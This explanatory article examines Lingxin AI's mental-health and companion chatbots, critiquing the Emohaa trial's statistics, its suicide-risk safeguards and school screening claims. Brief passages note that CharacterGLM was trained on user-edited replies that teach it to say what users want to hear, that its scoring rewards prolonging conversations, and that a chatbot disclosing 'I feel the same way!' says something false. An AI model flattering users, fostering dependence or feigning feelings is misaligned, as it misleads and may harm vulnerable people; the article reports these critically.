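# Lingxin AI: Minlie Huang's company for emotional support chatbots and its approach to safety

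## What is Lingxin AI, and why did Minlie Huang found it?

Lingxin AI (聆心智能, in full Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology) is a Chinese company that makes chatbots for emotional support and companionship. Minlie Huang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded it in late 2021 to bring his research group's conversation systems to market. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models (the programs behind most of today's chatbots), owns the company. English-language sources also call it Lingxin Intelligence or Ling Xin Intelligence.

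Lingxin has three product lines. Emohaa is a chatbot for people with anxiety, depression or insomnia. CharacterGLM is a language model that plays characters, for companion apps, games and education. The AI Space Station, which the company sells to schools, is a soundproof cabin where students can talk to an AI counsellor.

These products are of two kinds. An emotional support chatbot comforts people in distress and helps them think through a problem, without claiming to treat illness. Emohaa also draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that teaches people to notice and revise the thoughts and habits that sustain distress. Companion AI plays a lasting character that the user talks to for company or entertainment. The same language model can drive both, and they may look alike on a phone, but a companion app makes its money from users who come back, whereas a support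 chatbot succeeds when the user copes better without it.

### The Emotional Chatting Machine

Huang leads Tsinghua's Conversational AI group (CoAI). According to Tsinghua University's *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, the group drew news coverage around the world in 2017 for a program that could answer a social media post in a chosen emotional tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Emotional Chatting Machine* as the first attempt to handle emotion in large-scale conversation generation. Earlier emotional dialogue systems relied on hand-written rules or small amounts of data, and the newer systems that learned from large collections of conversations aimed only at relevant and grammatical replies.

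The program depended on labelling its training data by emotion. Suppose every reply in a large collection of conversations carries a tag such as "sad" or "happy". A program that learns from the collection can then pick up how sad replies differ from happy ones. Later, an operator can supply a tag together with a new message and get back a reply in that tone. Researchers call this conditioning. In the notation of the paper, the program estimates

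$$P(Y \mid X, e) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X, e)$$

where X is the user's post, e is the chosen emotion, and Y is a reply of m words. The program writes the reply one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the post, the emotion and the words already written.

No large collection of conversations with such tags existed, so the group made one. They started with 23,105 sentences from the Chinese microblogging service Weibo, which human annotators had sorted into eight categories for a research competition. Zhou and colleagues dropped two categories, fear and surprise, because they were rare. They used the remaining sentences to train a classifier, a program that assigns a category to a text, to recognise anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness and "other". The best version classified 62.3 percent of its test sentences correctly. They then used the classifier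 to tag about 4.4 million replies from a far larger set of posts and replies, and trained the chatbot on them.

Tsinghua University's shorter account, which says the chatbot itself was trained on 23,000 sentences, therefore leaves out most of the data and the least reliable step in the process. If the classifier was as inaccurate on the new material as on its test, more than a third of the tags were wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the tags were noisy but judged the data good enough in practice.

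Supplying the tag alone tended to produce vague replies, and a tag that stays constant through a whole sentence can add emotion at the expense of grammar. The group added two mechanisms. The first is a numerical store of emotion that shrinks as the sentence proceeds and should reach zero at its end. The second divides the vocabulary into emotion words, such as "lovely", and neutral words, such as "day", with a switch that sets how much weight the emotion words get at each step.

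Three human judges then rated replies to 200 posts. On whether a reply expressed the requested emotion, the full program averaged 0.424 out of 1. An ordinary model scored 0.152, but it had no way to receive the request. A fairer comparison is with a version that received the emotion tag but lacked both added mechanisms, which scored 0.363. Content scores were similar, at 1.299 out of 2 for the full program, 1.255 for the ordinary model and 1.256 for the version with only the tag. An automatic test put the full program's emotional accuracy higher, at 77.3 percent, but it used the same error-prone classifier that had tagged the training data. The program was an advance, but it still failed to express the requested emotion more often than it succeeded.

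The program also could not decide which emotion a situation called for. In one sample post, someone was having the worst day ever and had arrived late because of traffic. With the emotion set to "like", the program answered "I am always here to support you." With "sad" it answered "It's depressing", and with "disgust", "Sometimes life just sucks." All three replies are fluent, but only the first offers much comfort. Zhou and colleagues left the choice of emotion to later work. They suggested that a chatbot might get its emotional leanings from a personality and background knowledge, or copy the emotion people most often show in reply to that kind of post.

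Neither suggestion amounts to emotional support, since the usual replies to a sad Weibo post may not help the person who wrote it. The lack of a category for fear also matters, because a chatbot for people with anxiety needs one, even if a chatbot for social media banter doesn't.

### The case for a commercial product

Huang told Tsinghua University that chatbots could make mental health support more available and relatively cheaper at a time when services are badly stretched, which is his argument for taking such systems out of the laboratory.

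The Chinese figures support his point about the shortage. Caixin's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's Mental Health Atlas 2020, which put China at about 8.6 mental health professionals per 100,000 people. Japan had 111.92 and Germany 223.76, roughly 13 and 26 times as many. The Atlas counts psychiatrists, mental health nurses, psychologists, social workers and other specialist staff. Caixin at one point describes them all as psychotherapists, which overstates the supply of talking therapy because many of them do other work.

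Healthy China Action, a government health programme that began in 2019, put the prevalence of depression at 2.1 percent and of anxiety disorders at 4.98 percent. Those rates work out at around 240 people with depression and 580 with an anxiety disorder for every mental health professional of any kind, though some people have both. In March 2026 the National Health Commission and 24 other departments issued a plan to build a comprehensive system of psychological services and crisis intervention by 2030, and that system will need still more staff.

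Huang's other argument is cost. Caixin reports that an hour with a therapist in China can cost hundreds or even thousands of yuan, while the apps are free or cost tens of yuan a month. Stigma also keeps some people away from clinics, although the case Huang made to his university rests on availability and price. People who use a program don't have to admit distress to another person, and Lingxin offers students anonymity in its cabins.

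The staff shortage may only partly justify the product, because the staffing figures cover people whose work includes treating illness, while the consumer apps mostly address milder problems. According to Caixin, the apps' makers avoid the label of psychological counselling and offer companionship for mild distress, and most users want self-improvement rather than help in a crisis. An app could serve all of those users well without shortening the queue at the psychiatric clinic.

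A chatbot might shorten the queue indirectly, if early support keeps some people from becoming ill, and it might also identify serious cases sooner. Huang stresses the early detection of depression and suicidal thoughts, and says that for now chatbots should work under human supervision. But chatbots need trained people to supervise them and respond to the cases they detect, and China has too few. The shortage is a good reason to try chatbots, and also to ask who will respond when one detects a serious case.

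### From university group to Zhipu subsidiary

Huang started the company with another Tsinghua researcher, whom the university's feature does not name. *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型* (Zheng, 2023), a report on the launch of CharacterGLM for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, names one co-founder, Zheng Shuliang, and the chief executive at the time, Zhang Yijia. It says the company was incubated in Tsinghua's computer science department. It is unclear whether Zheng Shuliang is the researcher mentioned in the university's feature.

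Tsinghua alumni founded Zhipu in 2019. According to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, Zhipu invested in Lingxin's angel round (the first outside money a start-up raises) in 2021 and in its pre-A round, another early round, in 2023. By the summer of 2023 the two companies were also building products together. CharacterGLM, which Lingxin released that August, is an adaptation of Zhipu's GLM model.

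Lingxin promoted CharacterGLM for education, companionship, games and entertainment, uses not closely related to the shortage of therapists. The company was also testing AiU, an app in which users create AI characters and chat with them. In the same month, it invited users to try Echo, a language model it had developed with Huang's group to offer empathy and companionship. Lingxin had already moved well into companion AI before its ownership changed.

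Weeks later, on 22 September 2023, the Chinese business news site 36Kr reported that Zhipu had acquired the whole company. TechNode carried the story in English and cited an unnamed industry insider who valued the company at "hundreds of millions of yuan".

Zhipu later confirmed the purchase to investors and gave a much lower figure. It already held about 5.02 percent of Lingxin, and in September 2023 it signed agreements to buy the other 94.98 percent from nine shareholders, including Huang, for 73,004,600 yuan in cash, or about 10 million US dollars. That price valued the whole company at roughly 77 million yuan. The parties had referred to an independent valuation of Lingxin's net assets as of 31 May 2023. Such a valuation can easily miss the worth of a research team, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Still, a cash price that the buyer disclosed to investors is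 better evidence than an anonymous estimate. Zhipu said it wanted to expand its share of China's AI market, and it finished paying on 24 October 2024.

The available evidence indicates that Zhipu owns all of Lingxin. Zhipu told investors at the end of 2025 that it had made no other material acquisitions or disposals, although a later sale of so small a company might not count as material. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first developer of large language models anywhere to list its shares, and ended the day with a market value of 57.5 billion Hong Kong dollars, as Lv (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Lingxin is a very small part of Zhipu, which did not include it among the subsidiaries that contribute materially to its results.

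It is less clear who runs Lingxin from day to day. Zhang Yijia was chief executive in August 2023, before the sale, but may have left since. In May 2026, Caixin still introduced the company through Huang, its founder, and reported results from its work in schools that he had announced in December 2025. He evidently still speaks publicly about Lingxin's work, but it is unclear whether he holds an executive post there, and he sold his shares to Zhipu. Whatever Huang says a provider should do, Lingxin's owner has final control over its budget and products.

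## How does Emohaa work, and does it help people?

Emohaa is the Lingxin product closest to Huang's original case for the company, and the one his team tested in a randomised trial. *A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and reports the results. Huang is the last of its eight authors.

Emohaa consists of two programs that people use through WeChat, China's main messaging app. CBT-Bot leads them through scripted CBT exercises. ES-Bot holds open-ended conversations, and a language model writes its replies.

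### The scripted exercises

CBT-Bot's designers wrote all of its replies in advance, and the user gets them by tapping options on the screen.

Some of its exercises deal with automatic thoughts, the snap judgements people make, often without noticing, such as assuming a friend is angry because she hasn't replied. The user reads about a person in a difficult situation, chooses how that person should approach it, and reports how confident they are in the choice. CBT-Bot then shows the answer its designers consider correct. Practising on other people's problems is meant to make it easier for users to question their own thoughts.

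The rest are more than 20 writing exercises on different topics. Each takes the user through a diary entry step by step. Sabour and colleagues included them because earlier studies had found that writing about stressful events improves people's health. After an exercise, the user picks words from a list to describe their mood.

A script has a safety advantage because its designers have read everything the program can tell a user. But it can't respond to anything they didn't foresee, so Emohaa also includes ES-Bot.

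### How ES-Bot answers a message

Huang's 2017 program, the Emotional Chatting Machine, needed an operator to choose the emotion of each reply. ES-Bot automatically selects a way of helping instead of an emotion. The options come from ESConv, a collection of English support conversations that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, another paper from Huang's group.

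Liu and colleagues started from the psychologist Clara Hill's three stages of helping, which are exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is difficult and risky for an inexperienced helper. For similar reasons, they dropped challenging a person's irrational beliefs. That is one of the central skills in CBT, so in Emohaa the scripts largely handle it.

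Seven strategies remained, plus a category for everything else. A supporter can ask a question, restate what the person said, reflect their feelings, disclose something similar about themselves, reassure them, suggest something to do, or give information.

Liu and colleagues then hired people online to play supporters and help-seekers. Of 5,449 applicants for the supporter role, 425 passed the training. Supporters had to pick a strategy before writing each message, so each message was labeled with its strategy. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their distress from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and one criterion for a good conversation was a drop of at least one point. The finished collection has 1,300 conversations, according to *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025).

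Liu and colleagues wanted to capture the support that friends, peers and relatives give each other, not professional counselling. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, describes the collection as insufficient for real-world scenarios and for the full range of counselling strategies. Self-disclosure is also an odd strategy to teach a chatbot. One of its example sentences begins "I feel the same way!", which is false when a chatbot says it.

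For Emohaa, a student of English with a background in psychology translated the conversations into Chinese. Another student translated them back, and three professionals compared the versions and settled the wording. The team then used the conversations to adapt EVA2.0, an existing Chinese dialogue model. If C is the conversation so far, s a strategy and Y a reply of m words, ES-Bot's two steps can be written as

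$$P(s, Y \mid C) = P(s \mid C)\,\prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, s)$$

The first factor is the choice of strategy. The rest is word-by-word writing, as in the Emotional Chatting Machine, but with the strategy instead of the emotion tag.

A user might write, "My manager says I may lose my job. I lie awake every night and I don't see the point any more." ES-Bot adds this message to the conversation so far and picks a strategy. If it picks a question, it might reply, "How long have you been sleeping so badly?" If it picks reflection of feelings, it might reply, "You sound exhausted, and frightened about what comes next." It could also go straight to a suggestion, such as taking a few deep breaths before bed. All three replies would be fluent, but Liu and colleagues warn that advice can be offensive or even harmful when the supporter hasn't yet found out what is wrong.

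Meanwhile, a separate suicide-risk classifier checks the user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts. The team built it on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt to sort texts into categories. The last words of the invented message are a hard case, since they could be about the job or about being alive. If the classifier treats them as a sign of risk, Emohaa gives the user contact details for help; otherwise the user gets only the ordinary reply. Sabour and colleagues describe no step in which the program itself alerts a person.

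ES-Bot could also process only 128 words at a time, so in a long conversation it could no longer use what the user had written at the beginning. Ten people in the trial complained of rigid conversations and eight of replies that were irrelevant or out of context. Of the 31 who rated ES-Bot, 14 wanted its replies to be less rigid. Even so, 24 of the 31 thought it an appropriate chatting partner and 18 felt heard. Participants also complained about CBT-Bot, mainly its bugs, unclear instructions and lack of choice.

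### What the trial found

The team recruited adults through an online poster that colleagues and friends shared on social media, and turned away anyone already in therapy. It randomly assigned the 301 eligible people to CBT-Bot alone, the full version with both programs, or a waiting list. Before the study started, it removed 38 who had not completed the first questionnaires and 16 whose answers suggested a risk of suicide, leaving 247 people, including 190 women.

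For 21 days, both Emohaa groups had to complete an automatic-thought exercise and a diary entry every day. The full group also had to talk to ES-Bot daily. Staff checked every three days and reminded people who had fallen behind, but the full group still averaged seven conversations per person, a third of the 21 required.

| Group | People | Depression before | Depression after | Change in depression | Change in anxiety |
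|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT-Bot only | 72 | 17.32 | 16.15 | −1.17 | −2.03 |
| Full Emohaa | 70 | 16.64 | 15.15 | −1.49 | −2.22 |
| Waiting list | 105 | 15.67 | 16.65 | +0.98 | −1.38 |

Depression scores fell by 1.49 points in the full group and rose by 0.98 on the waiting list, a gap of 2.47 points. That is modest on a scale that runs from 9 to 36, and about two fifths of it comes from the waiting list getting worse. The waiting list also began with the lowest score, so some of the gap may be scores moving back towards the average, as they tend to on a second measurement, although the differences at the start were not statistically significant.

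Most researchers score the nine questions on the PHQ-9 questionnaire from 0 to 3, but Sabour and colleagues scored them from 1 to 4. On the usual scoring, the average participant began at about 7.4, which counts as mild depression, although Sabour and colleagues call it moderate. The trial is therefore most informative about people with fairly mild symptoms.

Negative feelings and insomnia also improved compared with the waiting-list group. Anxiety fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Positive feelings did not improve.

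Adding ES-Bot made no significant difference to any of these results. The trial had no group that used ES-Bot alone, because the team thought its replies were not yet coherent enough for a direct comparison with the scripts. Any benefit the trial shows could therefore come entirely from the exercises, which need no language model. Better evidence for open-ended conversation comes from another Chinese team. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), led by Feng Huang and not Minlie Huang, ran a two-week randomised trial with 202 participants of a counselling chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users improved more than a control group on depression, anxiety and loneliness. This is encouraging for the approach, but GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the one Emohaa used at the time.

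A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing for now, while participants using Emohaa have a daily routine, staff who check on them and a reason to expect improvement. The trial can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the program's content.

### Dropout and other problems

Only 134 of the 247 people answered the final questionnaires. Sabour and colleagues handled the missing answers in two ways and got very different results.

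The main analysis was intention-to-treat, which is meant to count everyone assigned to a group, including those who drop out, though this one left out the 54 people removed before the start. Where a final score was missing, the team used the person's last known score. For the 113 dropouts, that was their score from before the trial, so the analysis assumed they had not changed. The effect on depression had an eta squared of 0.050, meaning that a person's group accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how much people changed.

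The team also ran a completer analysis, which includes only the participants who stayed in the study. In that analysis, eta squared for depression was 0.230, more than four times as large, and anxiety also improved.

Part of the difference arises because the whole-group average counts people who left as unchanged. If half of a group improves by four points and the other half leaves, the average improvement is four points among completers but two across the whole group. Selection may widen the gap, because people who find an app useless have more reason to abandon it, so those who remain are likely to be the ones it suits. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to what happens when a clinic or school offers Emohaa to everyone, though it is still partly guesswork about people nobody measured again.

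The main analysis has another problem. It counts dropouts as unchanged, which can only pull a group's average change towards zero, but some of the waiting list's changes got bigger. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022), the preprint of the study, reports that anxiety fell by 0.19 points among people who stayed on the waiting list. Adding people with no change should make that fall even smaller, yet the journal's figure is 1.38. Similarly, negative feelings did not change among those who stayed on the waiting list, but the whole group had a significant rise of 1.64 points.

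These figures can't all be right, unless the team filled the gaps in some way it did not describe. The error could understate or overstate Emohaa's benefits. If anxiety in the waiting-list group fell less than reported, Emohaa might have shown a benefit for anxiety, and if that group's negative feelings did not rise, Emohaa's benefit on that measure would be smaller.

Sabour and colleagues also misinterpreted a test of whether the missing answers were missing completely at random. They took a p-value below 0.001 as showing random dropout, but the test assumes that the answers are missing completely at random, and such a small p-value is evidence against that assumption. The dropouts did resemble the other participants in age, sex and starting scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

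The journal version also presents 45.04 as the statistic for the difference between groups in how anxiety changed among completers. In the preprint, 45.04 is the statistic for change over time across all groups, and the one for the difference between groups is 12.00, which is still significant. The reported effect size is consistent with the preprint's version. One p-value appears as 1.208, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The trial's length is 21 days in the description of its methods but two weeks in the discussion of its limitations. Tsinghua University also gave the length as two weeks and wrote that the trial had recruited 134 people, which is the number who remained at the end.

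The claim that ES-Bot has a lasting benefit for sleep is even weaker. Three weeks after the trial, 16 people from the CBT-Bot group and 27 from the full group answered the questionnaires again. Sabour and colleagues reported that insomnia had returned to its starting level with CBT-Bot alone but had kept improving in the full group. Their test included all 142 people in the two groups, so 99 of the follow-up scores were copies of earlier ones. For the CBT-Bot group's average to rise from 15.29 back to 17.22, the 16 who answered would have had to worsen by an average of almost nine points. They wrote that too few people responded to conclude that ES-Bot was better, but they still presented a possible long-term benefit for insomnia in their conclusions.

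Four of the eight authors gave a company affiliation in the preprint, and Sabour and colleagues list four, including Huang, as Lingxin employees in the published paper's statement of competing interests. The errors don't consistently favour the product, so carelessness seems a likelier explanation than bias. But people with a stake in Emohaa designed and analysed its main trial, and the errors are a good reason to want an independent one. For now, the trial is weak evidence that using Emohaa under supervision for three weeks eases mild depression slightly more than waiting does.

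### What the trial leaves open about suicide risk

The 16 people removed for suicide risk had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, and the team referred them for professional help. Because they were removed, the trial did not test Emohaa on the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous, and the classifier had few real cases to find.

Sabour and colleagues did not report the classifier's accuracy or how often it raised an alarm during the trial, and neither figure appears to have been published since. Judging the classifier would require knowing what share of messages with real signs of risk it catches and what share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 messages in 10,000 show suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would catch 18 and raise about 100 false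 alarms. Those false alarms would do little harm if an alarm only displays a phone number, but would take up a good deal of scarce time if a counsellor has to follow up each one.

Figures of this kind are commonly missing in the field. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 systems, including Emohaa, and found the accuracy of crisis detection largely unexplored or unreported. Several studies described no detailed plan for a crisis. HopeBot, a British chatbot that screens people for depression, missed suicidal messages in a simulation and answered with generic reassurance.

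By that standard Emohaa was among the better-protected systems, since it had a dedicated classifier with a defined response, but some systems went considerably further. Clinicians supervised every reply from Therabot, an American chatbot, and stepped in 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. Woebot, also American, screened what users wrote and checked its own replies for harmful language before showing them. When a Belgian system detected a high-risk topic, it stopped using its language model and switched to prewritten text about crisis lines. Sabour and colleagues describe nothing similar for Emohaa, whose classifier checks only what the user writes. Emohaa's trial was also not one of the two studies in the review that formally monitored harmful events, so its lack of reported harm is not strong evidence that none occurred.

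Olisaeloka and colleagues also say that human moderators monitored Emohaa's conversations and reviewed flagged content, but the trial paper describes lighter oversight. Staff checked usage every three days and looked at conversations to assess the chatbot's performance. Three days is far too long to wait in a crisis. The review is also unreliable on other details of Emohaa. It gives the length of the trial as eight weeks and assigns the writing exercises to ES-Bot.

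### Later trials

At least two more trials of Emohaa have followed, both sponsored by the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing rather than Lingxin. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Generated AI-informed Intervention (Emohaa) vs Group ACT vs WL on Emotional Distress* lists the earlier one as completed. It compared Emohaa with a waiting list and with group sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT that teaches people to live with difficult thoughts instead of fighting them. According to BiotechHunter, which also carries the registry entry, the trial ran from September to December 2024 with 80 participants and required 30 minutes a week with the chatbot for six weeks. Participants were 18 to 25 years old and had at least moderate symptoms. Syfrah's copy of the entry shows that the trial again excluded people at high risk of self-injury or suicide.

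The other trial is more ambitious. Epistemonikos' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress* (2025) describes a plan for 222 young people to receive Emohaa, individual counselling or a place on a waiting list, and to answer questionnaires six times, up to a month after the end. Syfrah lists an age range of 15 to 30 and a threshold for depression well above the average score in the 2023 trial. Emohaa may have been a rather different product by the time of this trial. BiotechHunter's summary describes a generative AI platform whose replies follow Hill's theory of helping, and does not mention scripted exercises.

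This design could show how much is lost, if anything, when a chatbot replaces a counsellor, which is important to Huang's argument about the shortage of care. The trial was due to finish in September 2025, and Tundra Space, a directory of clinical research, now lists it as completed. Neither trial's results seem to have been published yet.

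## What else has the company sold, and what risks do those products carry?

Besides Emohaa, Lingxin has sold CharacterGLM, a family of language models that play characters, and the AI Space Station, a counselling cabin for schools. CharacterGLM's designers wanted people to enjoy talking to it and form a lasting connection with it, which is a different goal from helping someone cope. The cabins' purpose is closer to Emohaa's, but they put the chatbot in schools, which have to act when a student is in danger.

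### How CharacterGLM plays a character

CharacterGLM was released in August 2023. Three months later, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) described in *CharacterGLM* how they had built the model. Huang is the paper's corresponding author, and Zhang Yijia, Lingxin's chief executive when the model came out, is a co-author.

The group further trained ChatGLM, a model from Tsinghua and Zhipu, on in-character conversations, producing versions with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anyone could download the smallest, and customers used the other two through an online interface.

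A character starts as a written profile with two parts. The first covers attributes, which mainly affect the content of the replies. These are identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, social relationships, and extras such as skills. The second covers behaviour, such as catchphrases, dialect, and a gentle or cold personality, which affects the tone. For example, a profile might describe a retired sailor from Qingdao who distrusts computers, misses his daughter in Canada and answers most questions with a proverb.

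Like Emohaa's ES-Bot, CharacterGLM writes its replies word by word, but it bases them on the character's profile instead of a support strategy. It never has to choose a way of helping before it writes, as ES-Bot did, so a user in distress gets whatever reply suits the character. That could matter a good deal, because one of the four categories of character in the training data is "virtual love", which includes stock figures such as the "Overbearing Boss".

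The group collected its conversations in four ways. Recruited workers talked in pairs, with one playing a character and the other playing a second character or an ordinary user. The group also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write conversations, which workers reworded because its Chinese was too formal. Workers picked other dialogues from novels and scripts. Finally, early users tried a prototype and changed any reply they disliked until it suited them, and the group trained the model on the results. This last method teaches a model to say what users want to hear, which may not help a lonely or distressed person.

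### How the group tested it

Ten annotators each created two characters, talked to every model for at least 20 turns per character, and scored the models from 1 to 5. Consistency means keeping to the profile, and engagement means holding the user's interest. These are the scores for some of the models:

| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
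| CharacterGLM, 66 billion | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 5.00 |
| CharacterGLM, 6 billion | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 4.92 |

MiniMax is a Chinese company whose model also specialised in characters. The largest CharacterGLM came first overall, but with only 20 characters, its 0.06 lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance. The publicly downloadable version did worse than GPT-3.5. All of these models are at least three years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what Lingxin sells today.

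In a second test, annotators saw replies from two models side by side and picked the better one at each turn. CharacterGLM won 44 percent of the time and GPT-4 won 45 percent, but in love scenes CharacterGLM led 55 percent to 40. Zhou and colleagues attributed this lead to the more neutral stance of OpenAI's models. Against MiniMax, CharacterGLM was slightly behind in the first five turns but seven points ahead in turns 16 to 20, which they interpreted as a strength in long conversations.

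The high safety scores offer limited reassurance. Annotators judged whether replies kept to ethical standards, and every model, including the weakest, scored at least 4.74 out of 5, so the scores can't be used to distinguish careful models from careless ones. Zhou and colleagues don't report trying to provoke harmful replies or testing the models with children or people in distress. Their plans for future work cover memory, self-awareness, characters that talk to each other, and a better understanding of users' mental states, but not safety.

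In one of their sample conversations, CharacterGLM plays a man who bullied the user at school because he had a crush on them, and who has now come to apologise. He pulls the user into his arms and lists the things he did. The user breaks free and accuses him of bullying them on purpose. He leans in again and says he thought they would find it cute. The annotator preferred CharacterGLM's reply to MiniMax's at every turn shown. CharacterGLM's replies are livelier, and adults may well enjoy them as fiction, but they would be unsuitable for a teenager who is being bullied.

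The group also checked each turn for five kinds of error, such as repetition and out-of-character replies, and added them up. They then subtracted the share of replies that steered the conversation and kept it going. Prolonging a conversation could therefore improve a model's score, even if the user would have been better off stopping.

Huang's group has since built a much larger test, *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has 22,859 human-annotated samples covering 3,956 characters and scores models on 11 dimensions. The group criticised earlier tests for often using a single category of character or only a few dimensions. CharacterGLM's side-by-side test had four categories but only 24 characters.

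### The companion apps

Lingxin advertised CharacterGLM as having six capacities, which co-founder Zheng Shuliang explained to the news site Huanqiu, according to Zheng's report on the launch. Personality covers a character's attitudes, opinions and way of speaking. Knowledge combines internet search with a private database of facts about the user and the character, which the system updates as they talk. Ability means humanlike reasoning, plus gestures and facial expressions. Socialisation means responding with empathy to the user's mood. Growth means characters develop over time, and values means replies fit human morals.

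The advertised list of capacities went somewhat beyond what the researchers thought they had solved. Three months later, Zhou and colleagues named characters' long-term memory and growth as a challenge for future work. Both accounts could be true if the database was added outside the model, but a customer reading the advertisement would probably have expected more than that. Values was the only capacity that directly concerned safety, and Zheng Shuliang gave no details about how the company achieved it.

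The company's own companion app was AiU, whose characters remembered what a user liked and changed as the user talked to them. Zhang Yuwei, who led the product, promised emotional companionship as well as practical help. It is unclear whether AiU opened fully to the public after closed testing in 2023, or whether it still runs.

Other firms also used the technology in their products. A video app used it to recreate six characters from a hit television series in a group chat that viewers could join. A developer of digital humans (animated figures that talk) used it to make them more emotionally expressive. Hongen, a children's education company, worked with Lingxin on a question-and-answer product with a cartoon-style personality. Hongen's product manager said the product launched in the first quarter of 2023, months before CharacterGLM came out, so it presumably first used an earlier model.

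Memory makes such characters better companions, but it also means storing personal facts about people who may be young or lonely. It may deepen emotional dependence, since a character that draws on a user's history is harder to give up. When Lingxin supplies only the model, its customer runs the app and decides who may use it, how long to keep conversations and what happens when someone mentions suicide. Those users lack the protection of a safeguard built for Emohaa unless the customer has a similar one.

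### The AI Space Station

Caixin reports that makers of AI mental health products have struggled to earn money from consumers and have turned to institutions, especially schools. Students can use Lingxin's soundproof cabins at any hour. Caixin describes the monitoring in them as anonymous and says the system can raise an alert in a crisis. Privacy is hard to find in a school, so students may value the cabin even if the chatbot is only moderately good.

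Lingxin has many competitors. *AI Cabin to Boost Teens' Mental Well-being* (Yu, 2024) describes a portable cabin from a company in Hebei province, with virtual characters on a screen. According to China Policy's *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'*, a platform from the speech technology company iFlytek is in more than 4,900 schools. Lingxin's assessment systems, psychology classes and AI-equipped rooms are in hundreds of schools.

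Lingxin does not appear to have published what the cabins record, how long it keeps the recordings, what triggers an alert or who receives one. The recipient matters most, because an alert at two in the morning could go to a counsellor's phone, a security desk, a parent or an inbox that nobody checks until Monday. The same software would therefore be far safer in some schools than in others.

China's Education Ministry has nevertheless encouraged products of this kind. In October 2025 it issued ten measures on the mental health of primary and secondary students, and in the eighth it asked local authorities to explore AI psychological assistants and smart stress-relief rooms. The measures do not certify any company's product. Many of them deal with causes of distress that no chatbot can remove, and they include limits on homework, fewer routine tests, enough sleep and two hours of physical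 activity a day (Guiyang Evening News, 2025).

According to China Policy, separate guidelines from 2025 let schoolchildren use AI for "appropriate psychological adjustment" under the supervision of teachers and parents. It is hard to see how a child alone in a soundproof, anonymous cabin would meet that requirement, unless supervision can mean that an adult hears about the conversation only when something goes wrong. The cabins may suit university students better, since most of them are adults.

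Experts quoted by China Policy worry about how accurately these systems recognise emotions, what happens to the data, and whether users will become dependent on virtual companions. Prothero (2026) reports in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* that the US non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab found that the market for AI mental health apps is unregulated and that some products can harm teenagers.

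### Screening 150,000 students

According to Caixin, Huang said in December 2025 that Lingxin's agent had completed psychological screenings of 150,000 students at several schools in four days. The figure appears in an AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with its article, and no first-hand record of his statement seems to be public.

The cabins can't have done most of this screening. If each screening takes ten minutes, one cabin can handle 48 students in an eight-hour day and 192 in four days, so 150,000 students would need about 780 cabins. The agent more likely ran on phones or school computers. A program can question that many people in four days, but we can't tell from the speed how many students it flagged, how many of those were really at risk, or whether anyone spoke to them afterwards.

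Lingxin has not published the accuracy of the screening, but assumed figures show the scale of the problem. Suppose that 2 percent of the students are at serious risk, and that the test flags 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the rest (its specificity).

| Assumed result | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 14,700 | 17,400 |
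| Cleared | 300 | 132,300 | 132,600 |
| Total | 3,000 | 147,000 | 150,000 |

The chance that a flagged student is really at serious risk is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.155$$

or about 16 percent. The test is right about nine students in ten in each group, but the group without serious risk is 49 times as large, so its errors swamp the list.

Someone then has to see 17,400 students. Shijingshan District Government's *石景山区贯彻落实《关于全面加强和改进新时代中小学校学生心理健康工作行动计划（2023—2025年）》实施方案*, a draft plan for a Beijing district, calls for at least one full-time mental health teacher in each school. Not every city has reached that level. Baotou Municipal Government's *包头市保护青少年心理健康三年行动计划（2026—2028年）* (2026), a plan for a city in Inner Mongolia, sets a target of filling 90 percent of the required full-time posts by the end of 2026 and 96 percent a year later.

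If the 150,000 students attended 100 schools of equal size, each with one such teacher, every teacher would get a list of 174 names, 27 of them at serious risk. At half an hour per student and six hours a day, the interviews would take about three weeks, during which the teacher could do little else. A student at serious risk near the bottom of the list would wait most of that time. Another three students at risk in each school would not be on the list, and their teachers might feel falsely reassured about them.

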